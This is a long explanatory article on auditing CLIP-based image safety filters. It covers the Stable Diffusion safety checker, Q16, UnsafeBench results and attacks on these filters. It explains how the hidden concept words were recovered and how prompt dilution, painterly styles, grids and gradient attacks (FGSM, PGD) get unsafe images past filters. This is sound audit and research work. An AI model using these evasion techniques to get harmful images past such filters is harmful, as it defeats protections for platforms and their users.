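# Auditing embedding-based content safety filters by analysing their internal features

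## How a safety filter built on embeddings works

An image safety filter is a program that decides whether a service may show or keep a picture. Online platforms run such filters on what users upload, and companies run them on what their image generators produce. Many filters first use a neural network to turn the picture into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that represents its content, and then do a small calculation on that list. Reusing a large network that somebody else has already trained saves the expense of training one. But the numbers are unlabelled, so an operator cannot tell just by looking at them what the filter responds to. Researchers have developed ways of breaking embeddings into parts that a person can name. It is an open question how far those methods reveal what a filter responds to, and whether that knowledge helps anyone make the filter harder to evade.

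### CLIP and its shared space

The embeddings usually come from CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI released in 2021. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested five popular image safety classifiers alongside larger models, and four of the five use CLIP.

One of CLIP's two networks encodes images and the other encodes text, and both produce vectors of the same length. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained them on 400 million pictures with accompanying text from the internet. Each training batch contains N of these pairs (N was 32,768), so there are N² possible pairings of a picture with a text, of which N are real. Training adjusts both encoders so that the real pairs have high cosine similarity and the others have low similarity. For each picture, the training procedure uses the similarity scores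 to assign a probability to every text in the batch, and penalises low probability on the true match. It does the same for each text over all the pictures.

This procedure places an image near the kind of text that accompanies such images on the web, without using any category such as "violent". Because the two encoders share one space, a system can classify an image by embedding it, embedding a short description of each class, and choosing the class whose description is nearest. Radford and colleagues call this zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled examples of the classes.

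"Nearest" here refers to angle. The cosine similarity of two vectors v and c is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(v, c) = (v · c) / (|v| |c|)

Cosine similarity runs from −1 for opposite directions, through 0 for a right angle, to 1 for the same direction. Common CLIP versions produce 512 or 768 numbers per picture, but this example uses two to keep the arithmetic simple. If a forbidden concept has the vector c = (3, 4) and a picture has the embedding a = (4, 3), their dot product is 3×4 + 4×3 = 24. Both vectors have length 5, so the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96, an angle of about 16 degrees. Doubling a to (8, 6) leaves the similarity at 0.96, because it depends only on direction. A second picture, b = (4, −3), has a dot product with c of 12 − 12 = 0, so its similarity is 0. A filter that blocks everything above 0.9 would stop the first picture and pass the second.

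### Three decision rules

The simplest design is that last sentence with more concepts. Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI released publicly in 2022, came with a filter of this kind, and Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out its logic from the code. The filter stores 17 concept vectors c₁ … c₁₇, each the CLIP embedding of some text, and a separate threshold tᵢ for each. With v as the embedding of the finished picture, the rule is:

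block if cos(v, cᵢ) > tᵢ for at least one i

Three more vectors represent "special care" concepts. When a picture is close to any of these, the filter lowers its 17 thresholds, which makes it more likely to block the picture. Building such a filter requires no training, only a list of words and a choice of thresholds. An operator can extend it by adding vectors, which can only increase what it blocks.

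A second design replaces the list with two vectors learned from examples. Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting (2022), in *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets*, built the best-known case, Q16. It takes its name from a question in a standard form for documenting datasets, which asks whether the data might offend, threaten or cause anxiety. They began with a pair of sentences, one describing a positive image and one a negative image, and embedded both with CLIP. Then they left CLIP itself untouched and adjusted the two embeddings by gradient descent until they separated morally good from morally bad pictures in a database that 2,716 people had rated. Sixty labelled pictures already brought accuracy above 90 percent. The resulting vectors z₊ and z₋ need not match any sentence a person could write. The rule is a comparison:

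flag if cos(v, z₋) > cos(v, z₊)

The length of v appears on both sides of the comparison, so it cancels. If u₊ and u₋ are the learned vectors scaled to length 1, the rule becomes v · (u₋ − u₊) > 0. Q16's verdict therefore depends on which side of a flat boundary through the origin the picture's embedding falls. A single direction in CLIP's space, u₋ − u₊, determines that boundary.

The third design learns such a boundary outright. A linear probe multiplies each entry of the embedding by a weight, adds the results and compares the sum with a threshold:

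flag if w · v + b > 0

where training on labelled pictures sets the weights w and the offset b. Two filters usually go under this heading. MultiHeaded, from *Unsafe Diffusion* (2023), puts five separate heads on a frozen CLIP encoder, for sexual, violent, disturbing, hateful and political images. LAION's *CLIP based NSFW Detector* (2022) turns a CLIP embedding into a single score between 0 and 1, where 1 means sexual or otherwise unsuitable content; LAION is a provider of large image-text datasets.

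Qu and colleagues list the LAION detector and MultiHeaded as linear probing, but their appendix gives the LAION detector a multi-layer head, and MultiHeaded's heads are two-layer networks. Their rule is therefore "flag if g(v) > t", where g is a small nonlinear function. A linear score would be easier to audit. If an embedding is a sum of parts, a linear score is the sum of what each part contributes, and an auditor can list those contributions exactly. Once g has a hidden layer, the effect of one part depends on which others are present, so the list becomes an approximation.

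### Where the filter sits

*SafeGuider* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three approaches: filtering the prompt before generation, filtering the image afterwards, and changing the generator itself. A prompt filter saves the computation of making an image that would be blocked, but it has to predict what the generator will draw, whereas an image filter checks the actual result. Stable Diffusion uses an image filter, which replaces any image it blocks with a black one.

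Filters in both places use embeddings. The filter that Qi and colleagues propose takes the vector that the generator's own text encoder computes at the end-of-prompt marker and passes it to a three-layer network. *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026) also checks the prompt. It measures how far the prompt's embedding lies from malicious and from benign examples, and a small classifier turns the two distances into a safety score. If the score is below a threshold, the system searches for the unsafe regions of the picture and alters them rather than stopping the generation.

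A third place to apply a filter is the training data, before any generator is trained on it. LAION has run both Q16 and its own detector over its datasets to report unsafe images. Schramowski and colleagues intended Q16 for this use, with people reviewing what it finds. They advise against removing specific images based on its output alone, because what it classifies as inappropriate may mostly reflect the annotators' views.

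In large commercial products, general vision-language models have taken over at least part of the filtering. These models take in pictures and text together and can apply a written policy. In April 2026, OpenAI described a first layer of safety classifiers for ChatGPT Images 2.0 that refuse requests, followed by a multimodal model "trained to reason about content policies" that checks text, input images and the finished picture. OpenAI's September 2026 description of Images 2.5 still includes the multimodal model, and OpenAI's list of system cards already includes version 2.6.

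Embedding-based filters remain common in research and in open tools. *SafeVision* (2025) compares a newer guardrail, which explains its verdicts, with systems that include Q16, MultiHeaded and the LAION detector. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) scored the output of image generators with a moderation API, then repeated the scoring with the *Unsafe Diffusion* classifier as a check. Cost is one reason these filters persist. Qu and colleagues paid about $20 and waited 50 minutes to classify a thousand images with GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision model. Those figures date from 2024, but newer models are unlikely to be cheaper than an embedding-based filter, which needs only a few multiplications on an embedding that the pipeline may already have computed.

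### Four kinds of failure

A filter may let a harmful picture through because its policy omits that kind of harm, rather than because the filter is inaccurate. Rando and colleagues found that all 17 concepts in Stable Diffusion's filter concern sexual content, so violent images pass. The filter has no vector for violence, so no change of threshold would fix this without blocking pictures more or less at random. Such an omission is a fault but not a bypass, a term that applies only to content the filter's policy forbids. To separate the two in their benchmark, Qu and colleagues read each classifier's documentation and training data and scored each classifier only on the categories it covers.

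An ordinary error occurs when the filter mis-scores and passes a picture that the policy forbids, even though nobody tried to disguise it. For instance, a detector trained on photographs may miss nudity in the style of a painting. Better training data can reduce such errors, and a test on a representative sample will estimate how often they occur.

A deliberate bypass is different because someone is searching for inputs the filter misses. They may change the wording of a prompt, alter pixels too slightly for anyone to notice, or write words into the picture. They may also dilute the forbidden content with unrelated content. In the two-number example, suppose a picture combines the content of a = (4, 3) with the unrelated content of b = (4, −3), and its embedding is their sum, (8, 0). Its similarity to the forbidden concept is 24/40 = 0.6, well under the threshold of 0.9, although everything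 that made the first picture objectionable is still there. Real encoders do not add contents so neatly, but Rando and colleagues report that unrelated detail reliably degrades the Stable Diffusion filter. An attacker needs only the cases that work, so an average error rate is a poor guide to this risk.

The last kind of error is the false alarm, a harmless picture that the filter blocks. When Schramowski and colleagues ran Q16 over ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs, it marked 40,501 of them. Gas masks were the largest class, with 797 images, and it also marked 554 images of ticks and 397 of spiders. A tick may well cause anxiety, so marking it is a defensible answer to the question on the form, but it would be a mistake to withhold the picture from a user for that reason. Moving a threshold reduces either false alarms or misses while increasing the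 other, and it does not add a category that the filter omits.

### What an attacker may know

An attacker may know nothing about the filter, see only its verdicts, or have its full weights. Dilution works even in the first case, since it does not require knowing which concepts the filter stores. An attacker who can see verdicts can also submit one variant after another and keep those that pass. An attacker with the weights does not need trial and error, because they can compute how the score changes with each pixel and adjust every pixel in the useful direction. Qu and colleagues attacked the open classifiers this way, changing no pixel value by more than 0.01, but had to leave out GPT-4V because its gradients are not available.

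Many deployments fall between these levels. Stable Diffusion's developers published the code and the concept vectors but withheld the words behind them, and Rando and colleagues recovered nearly all of those words. CLIP's weights are also public, so an attacker who correctly guesses which version a service uses lacks only the small rule on top. A bypass rate therefore means little unless the attacker's level of knowledge is reported with it. Anyone who runs an open generator at home can delete the filter, so resistance to bypass matters mostly where an operator controls the machine.

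### Why accuracy does not show what a filter tracks

Accuracy can mislead when most of the test images are safe. Of the 800 labelled images in *Unsafe Diffusion*, 580 are safe. A program that always answered "safe" would be right about 72.5 percent of the time on such a mix, and the Stable Diffusion filter scored 75 percent.

A balanced test set would fix that, but not the harder problem that two probes can score equally well while relying on different features. Suppose a weapons filter uses a two-number embedding, where the first number measures the presence of a weapon and the second the darkness of the scene. If every weapon in the test set appears at night and every harmless picture shows daylight, a probe with weights (1, 0) and a probe with weights (0, 1) both score 100 percent. But only the first would flag a weapon at noon, (1, 0), and only the second would flag a harmless street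 at midnight, (0, 1). An attacker who knew that the second probe was in use could evade it by brightening the scene, and the accuracy score would not reveal this weakness.

CLIP is open to this sort of confusion. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) worked on cases in which the background of a bird photograph, or a word written across an image, interferes with the classification of the object. Q16 reached 96.3 percent on the database that defined its task, and no one could have predicted the ticks from that figure. In the toy example, an auditor can read the weights directly because each entry of the embedding has a meaning. The entries of a real embedding generally have no individual meaning, so an auditor must first find directions that do. One way to look for them is with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a vector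 as a sum of a few learned features.

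## A deployed filter examined: the Stable Diffusion safety checker

Outsiders have examined few deployed filters as thoroughly as the one that came with Stable Diffusion, which its code calls the safety checker. Engineers added it late. Stability AI first released the generator in August 2022, to researchers only and without a filter. On 19 August, three days before the public release, von Platen (2022) was still editing the code that loads the checker. He worked with Hugging Face, which maintains Diffusers, a software library many people use to run Stable Diffusion. Rando and colleagues, most of them at ETH Zurich, examined the filter that September. Their study, later presented at a machine learning safety workshop, covers the 2022 filter for the first generation of Stable Diffusion.

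### The rule in the code

The code is public, and the post *safety checker* reprints it from version 0.32.0 of Diffusers. With v as the picture's embedding, cᵢ as one of the 17 concept vectors and tᵢ as its threshold, the code computes a score for each concept:

sᵢ = cos(v, cᵢ) − tᵢ + δ

The checker rounds each score to three decimal places and blocks the picture if any of the 17 is above zero. The adjustment δ is normally 0. It becomes 0.01, which has the same effect as lowering all 17 thresholds by 0.01, if the picture's similarity to any of the three "special care" vectors exceeds that vector's threshold. A special-care match never blocks a picture by itself, and matching all three vectors has no more effect than matching one.

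The pseudocode in the appendix of Rando and colleagues' paper reverses this step. It sets δ to 0 after a match and 0.01 otherwise, which would make the filter more lenient on the pictures it should treat most strictly. The step is correct in the paper's main text and in the separate version in Bumblebee, a library for the programming language Elixir.

The code contains only placeholders for the thresholds and loads the real values from a weights file. Rando and colleagues list these values. The 17 thresholds range from 0.18 to 0.22, and nine of them are 0.19. The three special-care thresholds are 0.19, 0.20 and 0.22.

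These cut-offs are much lower than the 0.9 in the earlier two-number example. A similarity of 0.19 corresponds to an angle of about 79 degrees, so the filter can block a picture whose embedding is nearly at a right angle to that of the forbidden concept. CLIP's training partly explains this. It rewards scoring a true pair higher than the false pairs in its batch, and adding the same amount to every score would not change the resulting probabilities. Training therefore does not fix how high a matching picture and text must score, so somebody has to find a workable cut-off for each concept. natolambert called the values "hand-engineered" in *Add safety module functionality to readme*, a change to a Stable Diffusion model card (the page that documents a model), and Bumblebee's programmers also describe them as set by hand. The post that reprints the code calls them learned but gives no evidence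 of training.

The developers have not published how they chose the values or what they tested them on. In the *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker* from CompVis, the Munich research group that helped create Stable Diffusion, the entries for training data, testing data and evaluation all read "More information needed".

For each picture, the code records the score on every concept and which concepts exceeded their thresholds, but it returns only the picture and a yes or no. For a blocked picture, the user gets a black image and a message suggesting a different prompt or random seed. *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter* (Boykis, 2022) describes a picture of dolphins that was blocked this way. Boykis could not find out which concept it had matched, although the code had recorded it. Rando and colleagues published a notebook that displays the matched concepts for any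 picture, but it is useful only to people who know what the 17 vectors stand for, which the developers had withheld.

### Recovering the hidden concepts

Each stored vector is the output of CLIP's text encoder for a word or short phrase. The encoder can't simply be run in reverse to recover the phrase, but it is public and always gives the same vector for the same text, so anyone can test a guess by encoding it and comparing the result with the stored vector. If the similarity is 1, the guess is almost certainly the original phrase.

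Rando and colleagues compare this to recovering a weak password from its hash, the scrambled value that a computer stores in place of the password. The concepts were easier to recover than most passwords because people who write a filter for explicit pictures choose from a fairly small vocabulary, which leaves few candidates to test. Related phrases also have similar CLIP embeddings, so a searcher can infer from a high score that a guess is close, whereas the cryptographic hash of a nearly correct password looks nothing like the hash of the correct one. The researchers first had to establish which version of CLIP the filter used, which they found in code changes that the developers had not yet merged. The computation then took about a minute on a graphics card that anyone could rent for less than a dollar.

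The researchers recovered 15 of the 17 concepts exactly, and two of the three special-care concepts. For the other three vectors, their best guesses had similarities of 0.93, 0.95 and 0.94. After they released the paper, someone told them that a plain list of the concepts was in a LAION repository that the Stable Diffusion developers had never linked to. The list confirmed the exact matches and supplied the missing phrases. It also contained five special-care concepts, while the filter has three, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

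One of the near misses had a similarity of 0.93 to the original phrase but missed the most serious part of its meaning, because the guess referred to nudity in general and the original concerned children. An auditor who labels a direction in CLIP's space with the nearest available word can make the same mistake, and will usually have no list to check the label against.

The method also requires the vectors to be unaltered text embeddings. Q16's trained vectors and a linear probe's weights are not, so for those filters an auditor needs a way to break a vector into parts, which is harder than testing guesses.

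### No concept for violence

All 17 recovered concepts are sexual, and the three special-care concepts all describe children. This explains why, in earlier tests by Rando and colleagues, the filter let through every kind of violent picture they generated, including violence against children. The special-care stage only lowers the thresholds for sexual concepts, so it does not help with these pictures. The filter also passed disturbing pictures of starvation and placed no limits on realistic pictures of real people.

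The Stable Diffusion model card that Boykis quotes lists "egregious violence and gore" as misuse, along with impersonating people without their consent. The model's makers told users not to create violent pictures but supplied a filter that never checked for them. They also wrote nothing that would have alerted developers building products on the model to this gap. In the discussion of natolambert's change to the model card, one user asked for at least broad hints about what the filter detected besides nudity, but it detected nothing else.

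If a filter passes a hundred violent pictures in an experiment, we know that it performs badly on violence, but not whether its threshold for violence is badly placed or missing. The filter's list of concepts shows whether it has such a threshold.

### False alarms for one politician

The list helped much less with false alarms. Rando and colleagues found that the filter blocked 8 of 15 attempts at a harmless request for pictures of Donald Trump in swimwear at a pool. The blocked pictures they reproduce are not explicit. When they kept the scene but changed the person to Joe Biden, the actor Penélope Cruz, an unnamed man or an unnamed woman, the filter blocked none of the pictures.

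Since the swimwear was the same throughout, bare skin cannot be the whole explanation. The blocked pictures the paper shows all exceeded the threshold for the broad concept "nsfw", and some also matched one or two others. Because "nsfw" doesn't describe a particular appearance, its embedding reflects the pictures and captions it appears with on the web. Those may well include mockery of politicians, though this is a guess that the study did not test. Rando and colleagues conclude more generally that unexpected associations in CLIP's embedding space can lead a filter to block some people's pictures disproportionately, even when the pictures break no rule.

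The experiment made only 15 attempts at this request. If they are a fair sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 75 percent. The researchers also found the case by chance and do not estimate how many other people the filter treats this way. Stable Diffusion drew all the pictures, and it may draw this subject in different poses or clothing from the others. The filter may have reacted to those differences rather than to the person. Running real photographs through the filter would separate the two explanations. Still, a filter that tracked only nudity should not have produced a gap this large between one swimmer and another.

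Other false alarms look stranger. The filter flagged Boykis's dolphins and two abstract images that a Twitter user had shared. Each abstract image matched a special-care concept as well as sexual ones. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2023), which needed an automatic way to label generated pictures, used Q16 with a separate nudity detector instead of the built-in checker because of the checker's high false positive rate. None of this shows how often the filter errs on a varied set of pictures, which benchmarks would need to measure.

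Knowing the 17 concept phrases, the researchers could identify which stored vector had matched the picture of the politician, but not what in the picture had brought its embedding close to that vector. The filter compares the picture's embedding with each stored vector, and recovering the phrases made that embedding no easier to interpret.

### Dilution

The filter also misses sexual pictures, which it was built to catch. Rando and colleagues got such pictures past it by adding details unrelated to nudity to the prompt. One prompt that placed the forbidden subject in a larger scene evaded the filter about 50 percent of the time. Their explanation is that the embedding of a picture with many things in it is far from the embedding of a single word.

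A toy model, which generalises the earlier two-number example, shows how the effect grows. Suppose again that an embedding is simply the sum of its contents. Let c be the direction of the forbidden concept and u the direction of everything else in the picture, both of length 1 and at right angles. If the forbidden content has weight a and the unrelated content has weight b, then v = ac + bu. The dot product of v with c is a, and the length of v is √(a² + b²), so:

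cos(v, c) = a / √(a² + b²)

If the amount of forbidden content, a, is fixed at 1, the similarity falls from 0.71 to 0.45 to 0.32 as the amount of other content, b, rises from 1 to 2 to 3. Cosine similarity measures how large a share of the embedding points towards the concept, but a policy against nudity applies however much else the picture contains.

Real pictures start from a similarity below 1, as the filter's thresholds show. If an undiluted picture scores 0.25 against a concept vector, and the unrelated content is at right angles to both, the same factor multiplies 0.25. The last column below compares the result with 0.19, the filter's most common threshold.

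| Weight of unrelated content (a = 1) | Similarity in the toy model | Score if the undiluted picture scores 0.25 | Verdict at a threshold of 0.19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.250 | block |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.177 | pass |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.112 | pass |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.079 | pass |

On these assumptions, the picture passes once the unrelated content has about 0.86 times the weight of the forbidden content. The special-care adjustment, which lowers the threshold to 0.18, raises that figure only to about 0.96. Rando and colleagues suspected, but did not test, that the special-care stage was also open to dilution, and these figures support their suspicion. Lowering the thresholds much further is unrealistic, because catching the picture in the last row would require a threshold below 0.08, which would presumably block a great many harmless pictures.

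The fall in the toy model comes entirely from dividing by the length of v, because the plain dot product equals a for every value of b. Leaving out the division would avoid the fall, but the score would then depend on the lengths of the embeddings. CLIP's training uses only the angles between embeddings, so there is no reason to expect their lengths to reliably measure how much a picture contains.

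The model is also crude in treating the extra details in a scene as being at exact right angles to the concept. They rarely are, and some would raise the score. But the model does explain why the attempt succeeds only some of the time, since the subject's prominence varies between generated pictures.

Rando and colleagues suggest dividing the picture into its components and checking each one separately. In the toy model, a region that contains only the forbidden content has b = 0 and gets its full score, whatever else is in the picture. They did not build or test such a filter. It would need a separate pass through the image encoder for each region, and each region would add a chance of a false alarm. If the filter wrongly blocked 1 percent of harmless regions, and its errors were independent, it would wrongly block nearly 10 percent of harmless pictures with ten regions. The operator could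 raise the thresholds to compensate, but the filter would then miss more harmful pictures. Cropping also removes context. A region of bare skin may come from a medical illustration or a beach, and some pictures are harmful only because of how their parts relate. Checking the whole picture as well as its regions would recover some of that context but add further chances of a false alarm.

They mention two other remedies. One is to train CLIP further so that explicit content counts for more in the embedding. In the toy model, doubling the weight of the forbidden content raises the similarity at b = 2 from 0.45 to 0.71, but an attacker can still lower it by adding more unrelated content. The other is to filter the text of the request as well, as OpenAI did for its DALL·E generator, so that a diluted request has to pass two different checks.

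### The argument over secrecy

The developers gave two different reasons for hiding the concepts. When Rando and colleagues reported their findings, the developers acknowledged that the filter was far from perfect and said they had wanted to limit users' exposure to explicit terms. The text that natolambert added to the model card gives the reason as "to reduce the likelihood of reverse-engineering this filter".

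Rando and colleagues accept the first reason as valid but think the harm outweighs it. They appeal to a principle in computer security, usually credited to the nineteenth-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, that a system should remain secure even when its workings are public. Documentation would let outsiders find gaps and let developers add protection where the filter has none. They also worry that a hidden list could be used for censorship, since users could not tell what it blocked. They ask developers to publish known weaknesses, as software makers do, and to name a contact for people who discover new ones. They think removing sensitive pictures from the training data would be even more effective than relying on any filter applied after an image is generated.

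The appeal to Kerckhoffs is slightly weaker than it sounds. A published cipher still has a secret key, which its owner can change if somebody steals it, but a similarity filter has no key. Once the filter's encoder, vectors and thresholds are public, an attacker can check any picture against it in private before submitting it. A company that runs a filter on its own servers therefore has a reason to keep some of the details secret.

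That reason had little force here, because the filter's makers had already published everything except the words. An attacker could test pictures against the filter without knowing what the vectors meant, and a determined searcher could recover the missing words with about a minute of computing. Honest developers had no reason to search, so they missed the fact they most needed, that the filter covered only sexual content. Even if the makers were right to withhold the exact words, they had no good reason to leave out the category, which they could have stated without printing any explicit terms.

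A developer can also publish a model's weights without documenting the model. Stability AI's *Stable Safety* presents open models as a way for researchers and authorities to "look under the hood". The checker met that standard from its public release, since anyone could download its vectors, but it took a research project to establish that none of them stood for violence.

### The checker since 2022

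The commit history of CompVis' *stable-diffusion-safety-checker* (2022), the repository that holds the weights file, shows an upload on 22 August 2022 and the addition of the model card on 25 November 2022. In November 2025 the repository still offered the 1.22-gigabyte file for download and had no further commits, so the concepts and thresholds were the same ones that Rando and colleagues had examined three years before. The post that reprints the code lists quick updates among the advantages of this kind of filter, but the official file never received a concept for violence.

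The checker remained part of the standard set-up for the first generation of models. In July 2025, Hugging Face's *Text-to-image*, the documentation for the Stable Diffusion pipeline, listed it as a component, and the setting that requires it was on by default. In August 2026, Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5*, a model card for a re-uploaded copy of that version, still directed users to the checker and described its concepts as intentionally hidden, almost four years after Rando and colleagues had published them. Hugging Face continues to maintain Diffusers. Releasebot's *diffusers Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists a release on 23 October 2026 that included work on the Stable Diffusion tests, and a security release on 27 October. Nothing in the record suggests that anyone has changed the official concepts in 2026.

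Later generators mostly did not include the safety checker. In the support thread *How to enable safety checker in stable-diffusion-2-1 pipeline?*, samulik asked how to switch it on for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and learned that the model's configuration did not include it. A reply in another thread, *SDXL Safety Checker*, confirms that the pipeline for the larger SDXL model does not include it either. Replies in both threads advised loading the old checker manually. Developers who did so were checking images from a newer, more capable generator against the same 17 concepts.

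## Benchmark tests of image safety classifiers

A benchmark estimates how often classifiers make mistakes by running several of them on the same labelled images. UnsafeBench (Qu et al., first posted in 2024 and published in revised form in 2025) compares the Stable Diffusion filter, Q16, MultiHeaded and the LAION detector with three vision-language models and NudeNet, a nudity classifier that does not use CLIP.

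### The images and their labels

The benchmark uses the 11 categories of unsafe content in a 2022 OpenAI policy, including violence, hate, self-harm and sexual content. Qu and colleagues turned the policy's definitions into 158 search phrases with the help of a language model. They took 5,815 web images from the LAION-5B dataset and 7,117 AI-generated images from Lexica, a gallery of pictures made mostly with Stable Diffusion. Two of the researchers labelled each image as safe, unsafe or unusable, and a third settled disagreements. After they dropped the unusable images, 6,098 safe and 4,048 unsafe images remained.

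People often disagree about which images are unsafe. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement between annotators, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The 2024 version reports a moderate 0.47, which, with labels in these proportions, means that two annotators would agree on about two images in three. The revised version by Qu and colleagues reports 0.697, but the number of images with each label is unchanged, so they probably calculated agreement differently. With either figure, many of the labels are debatable, and even a very good classifier would not score close to 1.

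The safe images came from the same searches as the unsafe ones, so many are borderline. The researchers did this to make the test hard. A filter would probably raise fewer false alarms on ordinary holiday photographs.

### What F1 counts

Qu and colleagues score the classifiers with F1, which combines two rates. Precision is the share of flagged images that really are unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe images that the classifier flags. Let TP be the number of unsafe images it flags, FP the number of safe images it flags and FN the number of unsafe images it misses. Then:

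F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

The F1 formula does not count safe images that the classifier correctly passes. A classifier that labels every image safe therefore scores 0, however many safe images the test contains. One that labels every image unsafe has a recall of 1 and a precision of p, the share of images that are unsafe, so its F1 is 2p/(1 + p). In UnsafeBench p is about 0.40, which gives 0.57. Two open vision-language models, LLaVA and InstructBLIP, scored slightly lower overall, at 0.549 and 0.559. GPT-4V had the best overall score, 0.709, but its performance depended on the wording of the prompt, and it scored only 0.61 with the simplest of three prompts.

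### Sexual content, hate and self-harm

The Stable Diffusion filter did well on the one kind of content it covers. These are the F1 scores for sexual images:

| Classifier | Real images | AI-generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion filter | 0.833 | 0.727 |
| LAION detector | 0.783 | 0.678 |
| NudeNet | 0.650 | 0.596 |
| MultiHeaded | 0.692 | 0.815 |
| LLaVA | 0.674 | 0.866 |
| GPT-4V | 0.866 | 0.827 |

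On real images, the filter came close to GPT-4V, a far larger model. It did worse on generated images, even though it is meant to check a generator's output. Qu and colleagues attribute such gaps mainly to training data. The LAION detector and NudeNet were trained on web images and did worse on generated ones, while MultiHeaded was trained on 800 generated images and did better on them. But LLaVA also did better on generated images, although its training images came largely from the web. The gallery may have been a biased sample. If some of its users had left Stable Diffusion's filter on, the gallery would lack the images that the filter catches and over-represent the ones it misses.

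Scores for hate and self-harm were much lower. Q16 had the best F1 on hate, at 0.533, followed by GPT-4V at 0.423 and MultiHeaded at 0.292. On self-harm, GPT-4V and LLaVA both scored 0.590, and Q16 scored 0.483.

Part of the gap in F1 scores between categories arises because F1 depends on the share of images that are unsafe. In the hate category, Q16 missed 30.6 percent of the hateful images and wrongly flagged 16.6 percent of the others. GPT-4V missed 14.4 percent and wrongly flagged 42.5 percent. Together with the F1 scores, these rates imply that about 15 or 16 percent of the images in the category were hateful. If 40 percent had been hateful, the same error rates would have given Q16 an F1 of 0.71. F1 scores for categories with different shares of unsafe images are therefore not directly comparable. The error rates are still poor, though, and 58 hateful images got past both classifiers,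 including some that showed well-known extremist symbols.

### Artistic style and grid layout

To find out why some classifiers did worse on generated images, Qu and colleagues grouped the misclassified ones by CLIP embedding and looked at a typical image from each group. They found that many of the missed images showed unsafe content in the style of a painting, and many others were grids of four or nine small pictures.

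They then tested both patterns directly, starting with 40 real unsafe images, half sexual and half violent, that the classifiers had identified correctly. From each image they made six versions in an increasingly strong oil-painting style and three grids, apparently by repeating smaller copies of the picture. After they removed cases in which the editing had changed the content, 17 originals and 153 variations remained. They tested NudeNet and the LAION detector for sexual content and Q16 for violence, and all three generally made more mistakes as the style grew stronger or the grid finer. They did not include the Stable Diffusion filter in this test.

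Seventeen images is a very small sample, and it is split between two categories. If one category had eight original images, one changed classification would move its score by 12.5 percentage points. The researchers also chose only images that the classifiers had classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100 percent and could only fall. The direction of the result is believable, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

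Even so, the verdicts changed while the unsafe content stayed the same, so the classifiers must respond partly to how an image looks. Grids of identical copies add no unrelated content, so such content cannot explain the errors on them. The errors may instead come from shrinking the image. In a picture 224 pixels wide, a common input size for CLIP, each copy in a four-by-four grid is only 56 pixels wide. The layout may also be unlike the classifier's training images, and the test did not separate these two explanations.

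### Changes too small to see

Repainting a picture makes it look different to both a person and a classifier, whereas an adversarial perturbation changes the classifier's verdict while leaving the picture looking the same to a person. Qu and colleagues limit the perturbation to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about two and a half of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.

A linear classifier shows why such small changes can matter. Suppose its score is a weighted sum of n pixel values with weights wᵢ, and each value may change by at most ε. An attacker who knows the weights can push every pixel in the direction that helps, so the changes add up:

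largest change in score = ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

Random noise pushes some pixels the right way and others the wrong way, so most of the effect cancels out. If all the weights are the same size, random changes of size ε typically move the score only 1/√n as much as chosen changes of the same size, where n is the number of pixel values. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the chosen changes are about 388 times as effective. Real encoders are roughly linear over very small changes, though not over larger ones.

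Qu and colleagues tested classifiers against random noise and three attacks that use the classifier's gradients, which show how the score changes with each pixel. FGSM adjusts the image once, PGD adjusts it up to 100 times, and DeepFool searches for a small change that moves the image across the decision boundary. They used three samples of 500 images that the classifier had judged correctly, and measured robust accuracy, the share of images still classified correctly after the change. The table gives their results on real images, except for the last row, which uses a mixed test set.

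| Classifier | Random noise | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion filter | 1.000 | 0.603 | 0.000 | 0.047 | 0.413 |
| Q16 | 1.000 | 0.497 | 0.002 | 0.170 | 0.417 |
| MultiHeaded | 1.000 | 0.707 | 0.001 | 0.321 | 0.507 |
| LAION detector | 0.999 | 0.603 | 0.001 | 0.423 | 0.507 |
| NudeNet | 1.000 | 0.105 | 0.000 | 0.092 | 0.299 |
| LLaVA | 0.945 | 0.784 | 0.712 | 0.458 | 0.725 |
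| LLaVA after fine-tuning | 0.986 | 0.960 | 0.926 | 0.936 | 0.952 |

No CLIP-based filter kept more than 0.2 percent of its correct classifications under PGD, on real or generated images. More than half of the Stable Diffusion filter's average of 0.413 comes from random noise, which is not an attack, and nearly all the rest comes from FGSM. The average therefore overstates how well the filter withstands attacks, because an attacker who can run FGSM can also run PGD, against which the filter kept none of its correct classifications.

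Qu and colleagues argue that building a classifier on a large pre-trained model such as CLIP makes it more robust, because the CLIP-based filters have higher averages than NudeNet. The PGD results do not support this conclusion, since all the filters fail almost completely under that attack. CLIP may make a filter harder to fool with a weak attack, without giving it any real protection against strong attacks such as PGD.

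In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) attacked the LAION detector with a larger limit of 8/255, about 0.03. With full access to the detector, they made it misclassify every unsafe image. With access to its CLIP encoder but not the small network on top, they still reduced detection from 99.6 to 28.2 percent, so keeping that network secret gives limited protection.

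They also showed that two images can have a high CLIP similarity without looking alike. Starting from a plain grey picture, they adjusted the pixels until its CLIP embedding matched that of a photograph. The result looked like noise, but its average similarity to the original was 0.99 using CLIP, compared with 0.07 using DINO, an image encoder trained without text.

### Was the stronger classifier tested hard enough?

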